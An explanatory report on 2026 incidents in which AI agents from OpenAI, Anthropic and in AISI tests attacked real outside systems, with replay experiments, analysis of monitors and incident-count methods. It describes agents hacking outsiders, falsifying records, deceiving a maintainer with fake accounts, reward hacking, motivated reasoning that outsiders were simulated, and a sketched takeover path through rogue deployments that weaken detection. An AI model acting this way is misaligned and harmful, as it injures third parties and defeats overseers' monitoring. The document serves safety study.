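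Many of the tasks could not be done as instructed. According to Wijk and colleagues, ExploitGym's designers estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs cannot be broken into through the specified weakness. That is more than the share of tasks that no model had solved, presumably because OpenAI's scorer had accepted some flags that models got in other ways.

Baum's inequality helps to explain why impossible tasks are dangerous. In the earlier example, honest work succeeded 40% of the time, and a monitor that caught half the shortcuts was enough to remove the incentive to take them. If honest work can never succeed, the monitor has to catch 90%. OpenAI's planned repair would increase the reward for honest behavior by giving credit to agents that correctly identify a broken task, ask for clarification or stop. If stopping earned 0.4 points, catching half the shortcuts would be enough again.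 The July tests were meant to measure the agents, so the incentives that shaped the agents' behavior presumably came from earlier training.

OpenAI has weaker evidence about where the other patterns came from. It reviewed training records with automated monitors and found that cheating and the most serious forms of unauthorised communication both rose during a training run that contributed to the main model. It says rewarding the cheating "may have contributed" to what happened in July. That is plausible, but two trends in one run don't establish a cause as well as Google's comparison did.

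The company also strengthened isolation and now requires monitoring of the chain of thought whenever its more capable models use tools in training or tests. If the staff on call cannot show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false, they are expected to pause the work. Hugging Face made repairs too, and its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

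OpenAI tested some of these protections against the incident. It found that the instructions and software that surround ChatGPT in ordinary use could reduce the model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than a hundredfold. It also concluded that its current chain-of-thought monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face.

These results are encouraging, but they have two weaknesses. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, an advantage they will not have against a new kind of failure. The monitors also depend on agents continuing to write out their reasoning candidly. In July, agents tried hard to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts that the outside investigators read contained successful falsifications, all apparently small tests. But the agents showed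 little interest in disguising their reasoning, which Wijk and colleagues think may be because OpenAI tries not to train on it. Google's error shows how a company could accidentally lose this candor.

### The terms of the outside investigation

During their six days at OpenAI, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt could examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI chose this period because agents first gained high-level access to one of its systems on 26 June and made their last significant attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. The period is reasonable for studying that attack, but it leaves out the first messages in May and the week after 13 July, when agents gained full administrator access to a group of OpenAI's research computers.

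The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel criticised the second omission. Platformer quotes him as saying that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up hidden copies of themselves inside OpenAI, or even having copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) outside the company. Patel doubted that either had happened, since the consequences would probably be visible by now. But the investigators could not check, because their terms did not cover that week, OpenAI's safeguards or its planned repairs.

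OpenAI also used its power to redact the investigators' report. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty of these quotations in the published version, and the investigators paraphrased others. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Those details would have helped outsiders judge where the behaviour came from.

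The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they acknowledged that this affected some of their decisions in drafting and in negotiating redactions. They stood by their conclusions, but the wording may be somewhat gentler as a result.

The investigators also struggled with the amount of material, only partly because of OpenAI's terms. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to AI assistants running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack. The assistants made errors that the investigators did not notice for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had submitted malicious code with an innocent description, and the assistant did not say plainly that this was deceptive.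 Wijk and colleagues found no sign that the assistants had lied to them but could not rule it out. People could not have read so much in six days, so a better investigation would have needed more time as well as wider access.

Outsiders had been asking OpenAI for details since July. In Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026), the company promised a technical report without giving a date. The day after that article appeared, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, called for "radical transparency" and for OpenAI to release the details for others to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's first announcement was publicity first and an admission of fault second. The reports of 26 August provided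 much of the detail outsiders had requested, and more than the law required. But outsiders still depend on OpenAI to learn what happened before and after the period it chose.

### Three readings of the same attack

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". It concluded that, without proper safeguards, highly capable agents can now get around technical controls and take dangerous actions that no person directed. It blamed both its models' behaviour and its own failure to protect internal tests as well as it protects its products. This explanation suits a company that wants to keep building such models, because it implies that better safeguards and training would make the work acceptable. But the incident has also delayed OpenAI's own work. The company paused some training, and in late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

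Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, was more alarmed. Speaking only for herself in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), she wrote that the attack felt like "more than 50% of the way" from the reward hacking publicly known six months earlier to a complete takeover by AI systems. In the earlier reward hacking, a single agent might edit a test so that its own program would pass. In July, more than a thousand agents cooperated for days, took risks for one another and worked on falsifying records.

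Cotra described how another jump of that size could lead to a takeover. Agents would first set up a *rogue deployment*, copies of a model that keep running inside the company without its knowledge. They would weaken the systems meant to detect them and would recruit newer, more capable models into the group. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the group could gain control of the development of later models. By then, governments and armed forces might depend on those models. Cotra expected agents to be capable of a rogue deployment within about six months. Some readers at first thought she was predicting a takeover in that time.

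Cotra presents "more than 50%" as an impression, and nobody has a scale on which to measure it. The remaining steps may be much harder than the ones the agents have taken. The most important difference is that the agents were trying to fool an automatic scorer and made little effort to hide from people. Cotra acknowledges this, but thinks they could easily have been more secretive if they had been concerned about human investigators. The July transcripts can't confirm that prediction, because the agents had a different aim. Her observation that the methods for fooling the scorer also falsified records that people read is better supported, because the investigators found such falsifications in their own data.

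People who see the attack as a security failure think both readings make it sound more mysterious than it was. One reader of Cotra's essay asked why OpenAI hadn't tested the agents on a computer with no connection to the internet or to other machines. Another wrote, "Just unplug the internet". Ward (2026), in *You cannot allow an AI to break the law*, points out that models were already known to cheat. In an experiment by Palisade Research, OpenAI's o3 model had to win at chess against a program it could not beat, and it tampered with the game in 88% of runs. Ward thinks nothing malfunctioned in such cases, because the models pursued their assigned objective in a way that people had not blocked. When the same behaviour later affected real companies, the protections that should have stopped it were ones a person could switch off.

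Willison (2026) repeated Martin Alderson's point that the victim, Hugging Face, gives attackers more openings than most companies do because it runs untrusted models and code from a great many people. Willison was also puzzled that OpenAI had not noticed what its agents were doing.

OpenAI's own findings support much of this view. The company had left out protections that it already used elsewhere, and its tests suggest that they would have helped a great deal, so their absence could reasonably be called the root cause. But the agents' training may also be a root cause, because agents that stopped when a task was impossible would probably not have attacked anyone, even with weak isolation. Which cause an investigator emphasizes depends partly on what they want to prevent. Someone who wants to run the next cybersecurity test safely can disconnect the computers, but a company that sells agents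 to book travel or write software has to give them access to other systems and needs to know how they will use it.

The security view also assumes that organisations will use the protections they have. OpenAI had tested the isolation of these agents, and its staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. Stronger isolation would have made the incident less likely, but the same people would have had to maintain it under the same pressure to get results.

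Baum goes further, arguing that although better monitoring helps, rewarding agents for results also rewards them for avoiding the monitor, and more training can make them better at it. Training them to respect safety rules may not solve this, because agents that can tell safety exercises from ordinary tasks may learn to follow the rules only in the exercises. This argument is theoretical, and OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that surroundings and instructions can still make a large difference. But if the reduction had applied evenly to the 700 attackers, seven would have remained, and a single agent's discovery was enough to bring hundreds of others into the attack on Hugging Face.

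## What happened when incidents were replayed as experiments

The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack could not rerun OpenAI's main model, so they could not find out what it would have done in other circumstances. Anthropic and the UK government's AISI also investigated incidents in 2026, and they still had access to the models involved. They restarted those models partway through an incident and compared how they behaved when given different facts.

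### How a replay works

Researchers pick a moment in the record shortly before the harmful act. They give the model what it had seen and written up to then, change one fact, and let it continue. A model does not act the same way every time, so they run both the changed and original versions many times. If the model repeats the harmful act in 70% of the original runs and 10% of the changed ones, the fact probably mattered. If both rates are 70%, the fact probably made no difference.

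The model must not reach real systems a second time, so another AI model makes up the replies that websites and other computers would have sent.

Researchers can also pause a copy of the run and ask the model, for example, whether its actions could hurt anyone. If the answer is no, the model may have failed to recognise the harm. If the answer is yes and the model still attacks in the other copies, recognising the harm was not enough to stop it, and engineers would need a different fix.

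A restarted model resumes after its earlier misconduct, so it may continue a pattern it would not have begun. The made-up replies may also reveal that the situation is artificial. Because AI models grade most of the runs, Anthropic trusts differences between conditions more than any single rate.

### Anthropic's four incidents

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its Claude models had got into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth, in records it had missed in its first search. The same outside company had built all the tests. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. Anthropic had also switched off the filters that normally block hacking, and the instructions did not specify which systems the models could attack.

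Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes what each model did:

- Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library of Python code. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.
- An internal research model lost its target when the test system automatically shut the machine down. It searched neighbouring machines, broke into another organisation's system, and stopped when it recognised a real company's name.
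- Opus 4.7 found a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. It downloaded data about the company's users and deleted records.
- An early version of Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target. It tried eight times to give up, but the command to end the task did not work, and it went on to take control of an outsider's machine.

In July Anthropic called the three incidents it knew of "closer to operational failures". The models had regularly described the internet as a simulation, so they seemed to have attacked real targets by mistake. If that diagnosis was right, Anthropic mainly needed to make sure its tests were disconnected from the internet.

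By 9 September, Anthropic still blamed the configuration error but had also found two kinds of misalignment: *biased reasoning*, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing, and *recklessness*, a tendency to keep trying to finish a task even when this could cause harm. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said. The July diagnosis had relied heavily on the models' chain of thought, and the replays let Anthropic check it.

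### Making the real world plainer

Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it thought the internet was simulated, in which case evidence that the internet was real should have stopped it. Anthropic added such evidence at two points, including the moment when the model was about to commit to publishing the malicious software. There, the evidence raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%. But the model still went ahead in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as without the added evidence.

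Anthropic tried different changes with the other models, and the results suggest that they had attacked for different reasons.

| Model | Change to the record or instructions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | No clear change in harmful actions |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the target was live on the public internet | It never published the software by the original route, but in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do so |
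| Research model | A fictitious name in place of the real company's | The share of runs in which it stopped attacking fell from 5.5% to none |
| Research model | Permission to end a broken task without penalty | It gave up in every run within four turns of losing its target |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
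| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the company's system forbidding access | It acted in 23% of runs, and nearly always only read information |

When asked, Opus 4.7 said 89% of the time that the company was real, but it also said 75% of the time that it had permission to enter the system. Clearer rules about permission would therefore do more for Opus 4.7 than further proof that the company existed. The research model mostly needed a way to quit. A reader of the summaries alone might have grouped these incidents together, since in both a test agent had broken into a stranger's computer. The replays show that one repair would not have fixed them all, which is good evidence for the engineering claim.

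Mythos 5 is the more worrying case because it could evidently recognise the signs that it was dealing with real systems, but not while it was working on the task. When Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, the copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated only about 1% that way.

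The model's answers to questions also changed during the run. Soon after it decided to publish the software, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world up to 88% of the time, but by the time it published, it almost never did. It admitted possible harm 27% of the time when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read, and 13% of the time otherwise. Anthropic also found signs of unspoken doubts in the model's internal activity, but considers that evidence weak.

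The model may have continued partly because it had already started. It stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder of the task's limits was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent given its rules at the start of a day-long task may therefore be less likely to follow them later.

When Anthropic restarted the research model at the point where it had recognised the company, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, even though it had looked more reassuring in the original incident, where it stopped by itself. If each further ten actions brought an independent 5.5% chance of stopping, the model would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, some runs might never have stopped.

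Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had goals beyond the assigned task or tried to evade oversight. The replays therefore support the worry that a capable system will do harm while pursuing an ordinary task, even when it has reason to think the harm is real. They provide little evidence about a system that hides long-term aims.

### Rebuilt scenarios and the search for a cause

Restarting a newer model partway through an older model's record is a poor test, because the newer model did not choose the earlier actions. Opus 5, a later model, declined to continue in every run that started from Mythos 5's record, but almost always continued when it started from the research model's record. So Anthropic also built new scenarios that resembled the incidents and ran each model from the start, with an AI auditor simulating the environment.

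In a cybersecurity task that nobody could solve within the rules, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The rate was 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both later models, but three older models had even lower rates, between 21% and 27%. Because Mythos 5 had an unusually high rate, comparing later models with it makes progress look steadier than it was.

Anthropic warns against treating these rates as estimates for ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to draw out misconduct. In every harmful run, the model also believed that something about the situation was fake, and the scenarios were in fact simulated. About a quarter of the time, Mythos 5 accepted that the computers were real but decided that the people it dealt with were bots or actors.

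The misconduct also occurred outside hacking tests. Anthropic set programming and data tasks that a model could not complete without probing or crossing the boundary of its test environment. Mythos 5 tried to cross it in 59% of runs, Opus 5 in 15% and Mythos 5.1 in none.

Anthropic then searched the models' training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause. Mild forms appeared in about 2 to 4% of the training episodes it checked. The rate stayed level or fell as training went on, though it should have risen if training had been rewarding this reasoning. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that it was in a simulation. Many of these episodes involved faulty tasks with no legitimate solution, and the websites in them really were simulated. Anthropic considers it possible that a model that spends most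 of its training in artificial settings learns to assume, when in doubt, that it is in one, but has not shown that this caused the incident.

There is better evidence for a contributing cause. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One practised on deliberately impossible tasks, where it could earn a reward only by accepting failure. Anthropic's staff found the other version more usable, and the company released it. Safety tests at the time showed only a small difference between the two. OpenAI's planned repair after the Hugging Face attack, which gives agents credit for stopping, is based on much the same idea as the training on impossible tasks.

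Anthropic now thinks that leaving out these tasks was a mistake. In a later experiment, it trained a half-finished version of the model on a wider range of such tasks. The model's average score on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, fell from about 5.2 to 2.8. The released Mythos 5, which came from the same half-finished version, averaged about 4.1. METR recommends this kind of comparison, which is much stronger evidence than a trend within one training run. The result suggests how to reduce biased reasoning, but doesn't explain why Mythos 5 had so much of it.

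Another experiment supports OpenAI's suspicion that rewarding models for cheating contributed to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic built a simplified version of that attack, and none of its eight ordinary models carried it out. But a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had deliberately trained on tasks that encouraged reward hacking carried it out in 38% of runs.

### The UK institute's incident

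AISI's tests went wrong in the same month as Anthropic's disclosure, but the institute had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. It wanted to test what the models could do with the resources of a capable human attacker, so it also switched off the developers' hacking filters. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs on two simulated networks. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

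Counting runs is more informative than counting actions, because one persistent agent can take many actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did something unsanctioned in nine of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in one of its 35 (about 3%).

In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project unrelated to the test. It created fake accounts and used them to press the maintainer to accept the change. A human reviewer spotted the code and refused it. On 28 July AISI's security staff noticed unusual traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

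AISI named several contributing causes. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions made it seem impossible within the rules. Staff had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and there was no real-time monitoring specifically for such conduct. But Mythos 5 also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions, so the mistake cannot be the whole explanation. As in Anthropic's incidents, the agent had referred to the people it targeted as if they were characters in the exercise. At first AISI could not tell how far the agent had believed this.

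### What happened when the target was said to be real

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI (2026) restarted Mythos 5 just before it submitted the malicious code. A long task produces more text than a model can read at once, so software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited one of these summaries. They first replaced misleading words, such as "personas" for real people, with neutral ones. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, for example that the maintainer's account was older than the exercise, that the maintainer was outside the permitted targets, and that the attack would affect real people.

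The researchers tested nine levels of clarification, from no clarifications to all 16 in steps of two, and ran each model 25 times at each level, for 225 runs per model. A simulator with no internet access supplied the outside world's replies. They counted a run as a continued attack if the model harmed the maintainer, tried to, or prepared to.

When given about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs.

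When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack the maintainer, Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 runs. With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, but even 31% is far below the rate without the instruction. A direct prohibition therefore worked much better than information about who would be hurt, but it didn't work every time. Järviniemi and colleagues note that operators would usually put such a rule in the task's main instructions, where it might have more effect than in a summary.

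Anthropic's replays had seemed more encouraging, because one plain sentence about the real internet was enough to block the model's original route. The position of the text may explain part of the difference. Anthropic put its sentence in the latest output the model read, while AISI put its clarifications in a long summary, after which the model had up to 50 turns to continue. Anthropic had found that a reminder lost much of its effect within three turns.

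Other models also attacked in cases where they answered separately that the attack would harm someone. Of the seven models in the main comparison, only Opus 5.5, a later Anthropic model, never continued the attack. But the size of the gap between the models' answers and their actions depends on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm someone, they found a clear gap only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

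When Mythos 5 claimed that the maintainer was simulated, its reasons were often bad. It most often cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep such files. It sometimes treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was invented. The researchers listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that the maintainer was not real, whereas random mistakes would sometimes have supported the opposite conclusion. Mythos 5 made these arguments more often than any other model tested, including less capable ones, so a lack of ability does not explain them.

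The bad arguments also became more common as the attack went on. In 18 of 25 runs, an AI reviewer judged that the evidence Mythos 5 saw counted against any link between the maintainer and the test. The evidence favoured a link in only one run. Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training favoured whatever conclusions let a model finish its task. Unlike Anthropic, they had no access to the training, so they could not test that explanation.

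Anthropic also analysed AISI's incident, and the two organisations shared their findings while they worked, so their conclusions about it are not fully independent. But Anthropic had already reached much the same diagnosis in September from its own incidents, using different tests, so the diagnosis is less likely to depend on the details of one experiment. Both organisations have agreed to let METR review their incidents. Anthropic's agreement gives METR access to its employees and to records from outside the period of the incidents. Wijk and colleagues largely lacked such access at OpenAI.

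### Why better results are hard to read

AISI also wrote 100 new scenarios to see how widespread the behaviour was. Each gave a model a simulated hacking task with a permitted target, and the researchers recorded whether the model tried to deliver malicious code to somebody else. The results look very different from Anthropic's, except for Mythos 5.

| Model | Anthropic's scenario: any severely harmful act | AISI's scenarios: tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider |
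|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 60% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 8% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0.3% |

Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity and deceiving a person, and its auditor tried to provoke this behavior. AISI's figures cover only the final stage of one kind of attack. A reader who saw only one column could conclude that the newer models were still dangerous or that the problem had almost disappeared, depending on which column it was.

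Some of the low rates are also less reassuring than they look. GPT-5.5, an older OpenAI model, never delivered malicious code, but in its reasoning it mostly cited practical obstacles, so it might have gone further if the attack had been easier. When Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 held back, they mostly wrote that the attack was harmful or out of scope.

Evaluation awareness makes even that reasoning hard to interpret. In just 2% of runs, Mythos 5 considered that it might be in an alignment test (a test of its conduct, not only its skill). The later Anthropic models considered this much more often, which may partly explain why they held back.

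A hypothetical model attacks in 40% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test of its conduct, and never attacks when it does. If it suspects a test in 95% of runs, researchers will see attacks in only 2%. Another model that attacks in 2% of runs regardless would get the same score but be far safer in real use. Researchers could look only at the runs in which a model doesn't mention being tested, but few such runs might remain, and models don't write down everything that affects their behaviour.

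A model may also decide that the world around it is fake without suspecting that anyone is judging its conduct. It may then think that harmful acts have no victims, which can make it look more dangerous than it is, whereas a model that suspects it is being judged can look safer than it is. GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of AISI's runs, but its reasoning usually described the replies it was getting as fabricated, which they were. The researchers therefore left it out of their main replay results.

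XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why the newer models did better. Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models knew they were being tested. The two explanations are compatible. Anthropic's comparison of differently trained versions is good evidence that training changes how a model reasons in tests. But the comparison also used simulated scenarios, so it can't show how much of the improvement would remain when the model thinks nobody is checking.

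This uncertainty does less to weaken the bad result for Mythos 5, because it rarely suspected an alignment test and still attacked.

### The crash-test objection

All these tests removed protections that are in the models ordinary users get. Hanania (2026), in *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?*, compares this to crash-testing cars with the seat belts, airbags and automatic brakes removed, and concluding from the damaged dummies that cars are inherently unsafe. He thinks the comparison fits most of the alarming AI security incidents. He accepts there is reason for concern but finds some of the coverage too alarmist.

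Much of the evidence supports him. AISI says its own design choices partly enabled the conduct, and that the public cannot buy these models in the configurations it tested. Anthropic found that its normal hacking filters would have blocked all three incidents it had studied in depth. It also thinks such behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked the model to carry out a cyberattack.

The rates in the replays are therefore not estimates of the danger to a customer. Suppose a model attacks an outsider in 60% of impossible hacking tasks, one in a thousand long tasks is such a task, and safeguards miss 1% of attacks. The 60% is close to Mythos 5's rate in AISI's scenarios, and the other figures are invented. An attack would then get through about six times in a million long tasks. Quoting only the 60% would greatly exaggerate the risk, but the safeguards matter too, because without them about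 600 attacks would get through.

AISI answers that misconduct in such a test is still important evidence of misalignment. Järviniemi and colleagues apply this even to runs in which a model says it is in a simulation. In the real incidents, models said they were in a simulation and were wrong. OpenAI also found that a model made such statements in 0.76% of its internal traffic outside tests. A developer therefore cannot dismiss an attack in a test because the model called it a game, since the model might say the same about a real attack.

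This is strong evidence against the view that the tests show nothing about the models. It is weaker evidence against Hanania's claim about the overall danger, because good safeguards can nearly always contain a model's bad tendency. The remaining disagreement is about how reliable the safeguards are and whether they fail for reasons unrelated to the model's behaviour.

Some AI safeguards depend on what the model writes. One of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews an agent's work afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the Python library incident. The model had repeatedly written that everything was simulated, which led the monitor to conclude that no real harm was occurring. When Anthropic removed the chain of thought and gave the monitor the rest of the record, the monitor flagged about half of the actions. Google's training error had taught a model to leave shortcuts out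 of its reasoning, whereas here the monitor could read the reasoning and was misled by it. The invented example's assumption that safeguards miss 1% of attacks could therefore be much too low for the models that most need safeguards.

Other safeguards did not have this weakness. Anthropic's hacking filters, using the model's actions alone, flagged more than 40% of the turns in each incident, and its new live monitors reliably caught attempts to leave the test environment. A company that uses several kinds of safeguards is much better protected than one that relies on reading the model's reasoning.

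But the developers and testers who handle the most capable models sometimes remove these safeguards on purpose, so they do work with models that lack them. These tests also reached the open internet and involved a real maintainer, unlike car crash tests, which are run on closed tracks. AISI now says a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. It no longer gives agents internet access by default in its hacking tests.

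## What counts of AI incidents can and cannot show

Replays measure how often a model misbehaves when researchers put it in a difficult situation, but not how often such situations arise in ordinary use or whether AI incidents are becoming more common. Several organisations count incidents, and their totals differ by a factor of several hundred, largely because they count different things.

*Move Fast and Mend Things* (Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) gives the sizes of two public collections of AI incidents, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, searched transcripts that users had shared for cases related to covert scheming by AI models. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers agents that AI companies use internally. An online summary of that report,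 *AI Safety Assessment · May 2026*, gives the number of incidents.

| Who counts | Where the cases come from | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Reports that contributors submit from news, industry and academic sources | Over 1,600 |
| OECD | International news stories that language models sort | Over 17,000 |
| Centre for Long-Term Resilience | More than 180,000 shared transcripts, October 2025 to March 2026 | 698 |
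| METR | Four AI companies | 44 |

What counts as one incident depends on the collection's rules. The AI Incident Database records all the misconduct in AISI's hacking tests as one incident, *Incident 1633*, although agents took 19 unsanctioned actions. The database also groups later cases with the same causes, harms and AI system under the first one as "variants", so a fault that recurs a thousand times could add only one incident to the total.

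### How a case gets into a collection

Many cases in the AI Incident Database, and all of the OECD's, come from the news, so a journalist has to report them first. The amount of coverage is also a poor guide to how serious an event was. The AI Incident Database holds 27 reports about a robot that killed a worker at a Volkswagen plant in Germany, and 27 about defamatory suggestions from an autocomplete feature. If a bank's software wrongly rejects loan applicants one at a time, the news may never cover it, because no single applicant can see the pattern.

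METR's cases depend on the voluntary cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Until a company approved the use of its non-public information, it could withdraw unannounced, and it could redact or anonymise that information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. The 44 incidents are therefore useful as examples, but they can't show which company's agents behave worst or how companies that didn't take part would compare.

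A change in how people collect cases can be mistaken for a change in how often they occur. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) uses incidents from AIAAIC, a collection of incidents and controversies involving AI and automation. It counts 346 incidents in the 18 months to October 2024 and 1,688 in the next 20 months, a rise from about 19 a month to 84. But the same data contain 9,688 AI products for the earlier period and only 755 new ones for the later period. Companies surely kept launching many AI products in 2025, so the drop must come mostly from how the researchers gathered them. Changes in data collection could also explain some of the rise in incidents.

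Researchers can avoid relying on the press by reading what users write. Rowe and colleagues used an AI model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and found about 575,000 that discussed AI harms. Some were complaints that seldom make the news, such as grief after a company discontinued an AI companion. But the posts also include fears about AI, and several people may write about the same event, so 575,000 is not a count of incidents.

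The AI model also made mistakes. Two researchers checked 50 posts it had accepted and 50 it had rejected. Rowe and colleagues' accuracy figures imply that the model wrongly accepted 15 of these posts and wrongly rejected one. At those rates, about 170,000 of the 575,000 posts would be mistakes, and the model would have missed up to 100,000 others. The estimate of missed posts is based on a single post, so it could be far off.

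Trends in the Reddit data are even harder to interpret. The researchers chose the 1,000 forums with the highest share of posts about AI harms in May and June 2026, the last two months they studied. This method could include a forum that had just begun to discuss AI harms and miss one that had lost interest in 2025. The number of posts about AI harms in the chosen forums would therefore tend to rise towards the end of the period even if nothing had changed on Reddit as a whole. Reddit's users are also younger, more often male and American, and better educated than the public.

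### A rising count and a falling rate

Even a complete list of incidents would not show whether AI systems were becoming safer, because people are using them more. In an invented example, people give AI agents 10 million tasks in one year, and 100 end in an incident. The next year they give agents 100 million tasks, and 500 end in an incident. Incidents have risen fivefold but use has risen tenfold, so the rate has halved, from 10 to 5 per million tasks.

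A newspaper could report that incidents had risen sharply, the agents' developer could reply that its product had become safer, and both would be right, because the total rose while the rate per task fell. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent with a task needs the rate, while a regulator deciding how many investigators to hire needs the total. The total also matters more for existential risk. If every incident had the same tiny chance of growing into a catastrophe, the danger would be about five times as great in the second year as in the first, even though each task was safer.

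The example assumes that people find the same share of incidents each year. If they found 10% in the first year and 50% in the second, the true number would have stayed at 1,000, and the rate would have fallen by 90%. A law requiring companies to report incidents could increase the share found, which would raise the count without any change in the systems.

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience counted 698 cases, or about one in every 260 shared transcripts. But people are more likely to share a conversation in which an AI did something strange, so the rate in ordinary use is probably much lower. Nobody can work out that rate from shared transcripts alone.

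### Deaths and nuisances in the same total

The robot that killed a worker and the autocomplete feature each count as one incident. AISI's case does too. The AI Incident Database lists it as having allegedly harmed software developers and GitHub users, although AISI identified no resulting harm. A total that mixes such different events can move in the opposite direction from the danger. If a collection has 1,000 minor and two severe incidents one year, and 800 minor and eight severe the next, the total falls by 19% while severe incidents quadruple.

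Nobody can correct for this by assuming a fixed ratio between minor and severe events, as safety managers did with Heinrich's triangle. It is better to grade each incident. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) charts incidents by how deceptive the agent was and how far it knowingly exceeded its user's limits. An agent that broke out of its test environment and lied about it would stand out there even if it had done no damage. The grades depend on judgement, but readers can examine and dispute each one, which they can't do with a total.

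Engineers can also use a collection of incidents as a reference library, without relying on how many it contains. Tang and colleagues built a tool that takes a description of a new AI product, finds past incidents that might be relevant, and suggests how something similar could go wrong. In a study with 21 people familiar with AI, participants considered a wider range of risks and used past incidents more often to justify their judgements. This fits the engineering claim, although the study examined how people assess risks and did not test whether their products later caused less harm. Missing cases make such a library less useful, but they do not distort it as they distort a trend, because a designer can still learn from one well-documented failure.

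### Anthropic's search of its own records

An AI company can find incidents by searching its own transcripts, without relying on journalists. Even then, the count can depend heavily on how it searches, as Anthropic's search for cases in which its models had broken into real systems shows.

In July 2026 Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought a model might have had internet access, and found three incidents. It relied on AI agents for the search because it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly and there were too many records to read. The agents missed a set of tests that had also been connected to the internet. Anthropic noticed the omission in August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR for a planned outside investigation, and found a fourth incident in that set. The incident dated from January, so evidence of it had been in the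 company's files for about seven months.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. An initial scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar or greater severity.

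Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The apparent rate fell by a factor of about 2,500 between the two searches, although the models' behavior had not changed. Neither rate is the chance that a model will attack a stranger when it has the opportunity, because most of the 481 million transcripts probably offered none. The count also depends partly on how an incident is defined. One incident consisted of four separate runs in which Opus 4.7 attacked the same company, so Anthropic could have counted seven harmful runs instead of four incidents.

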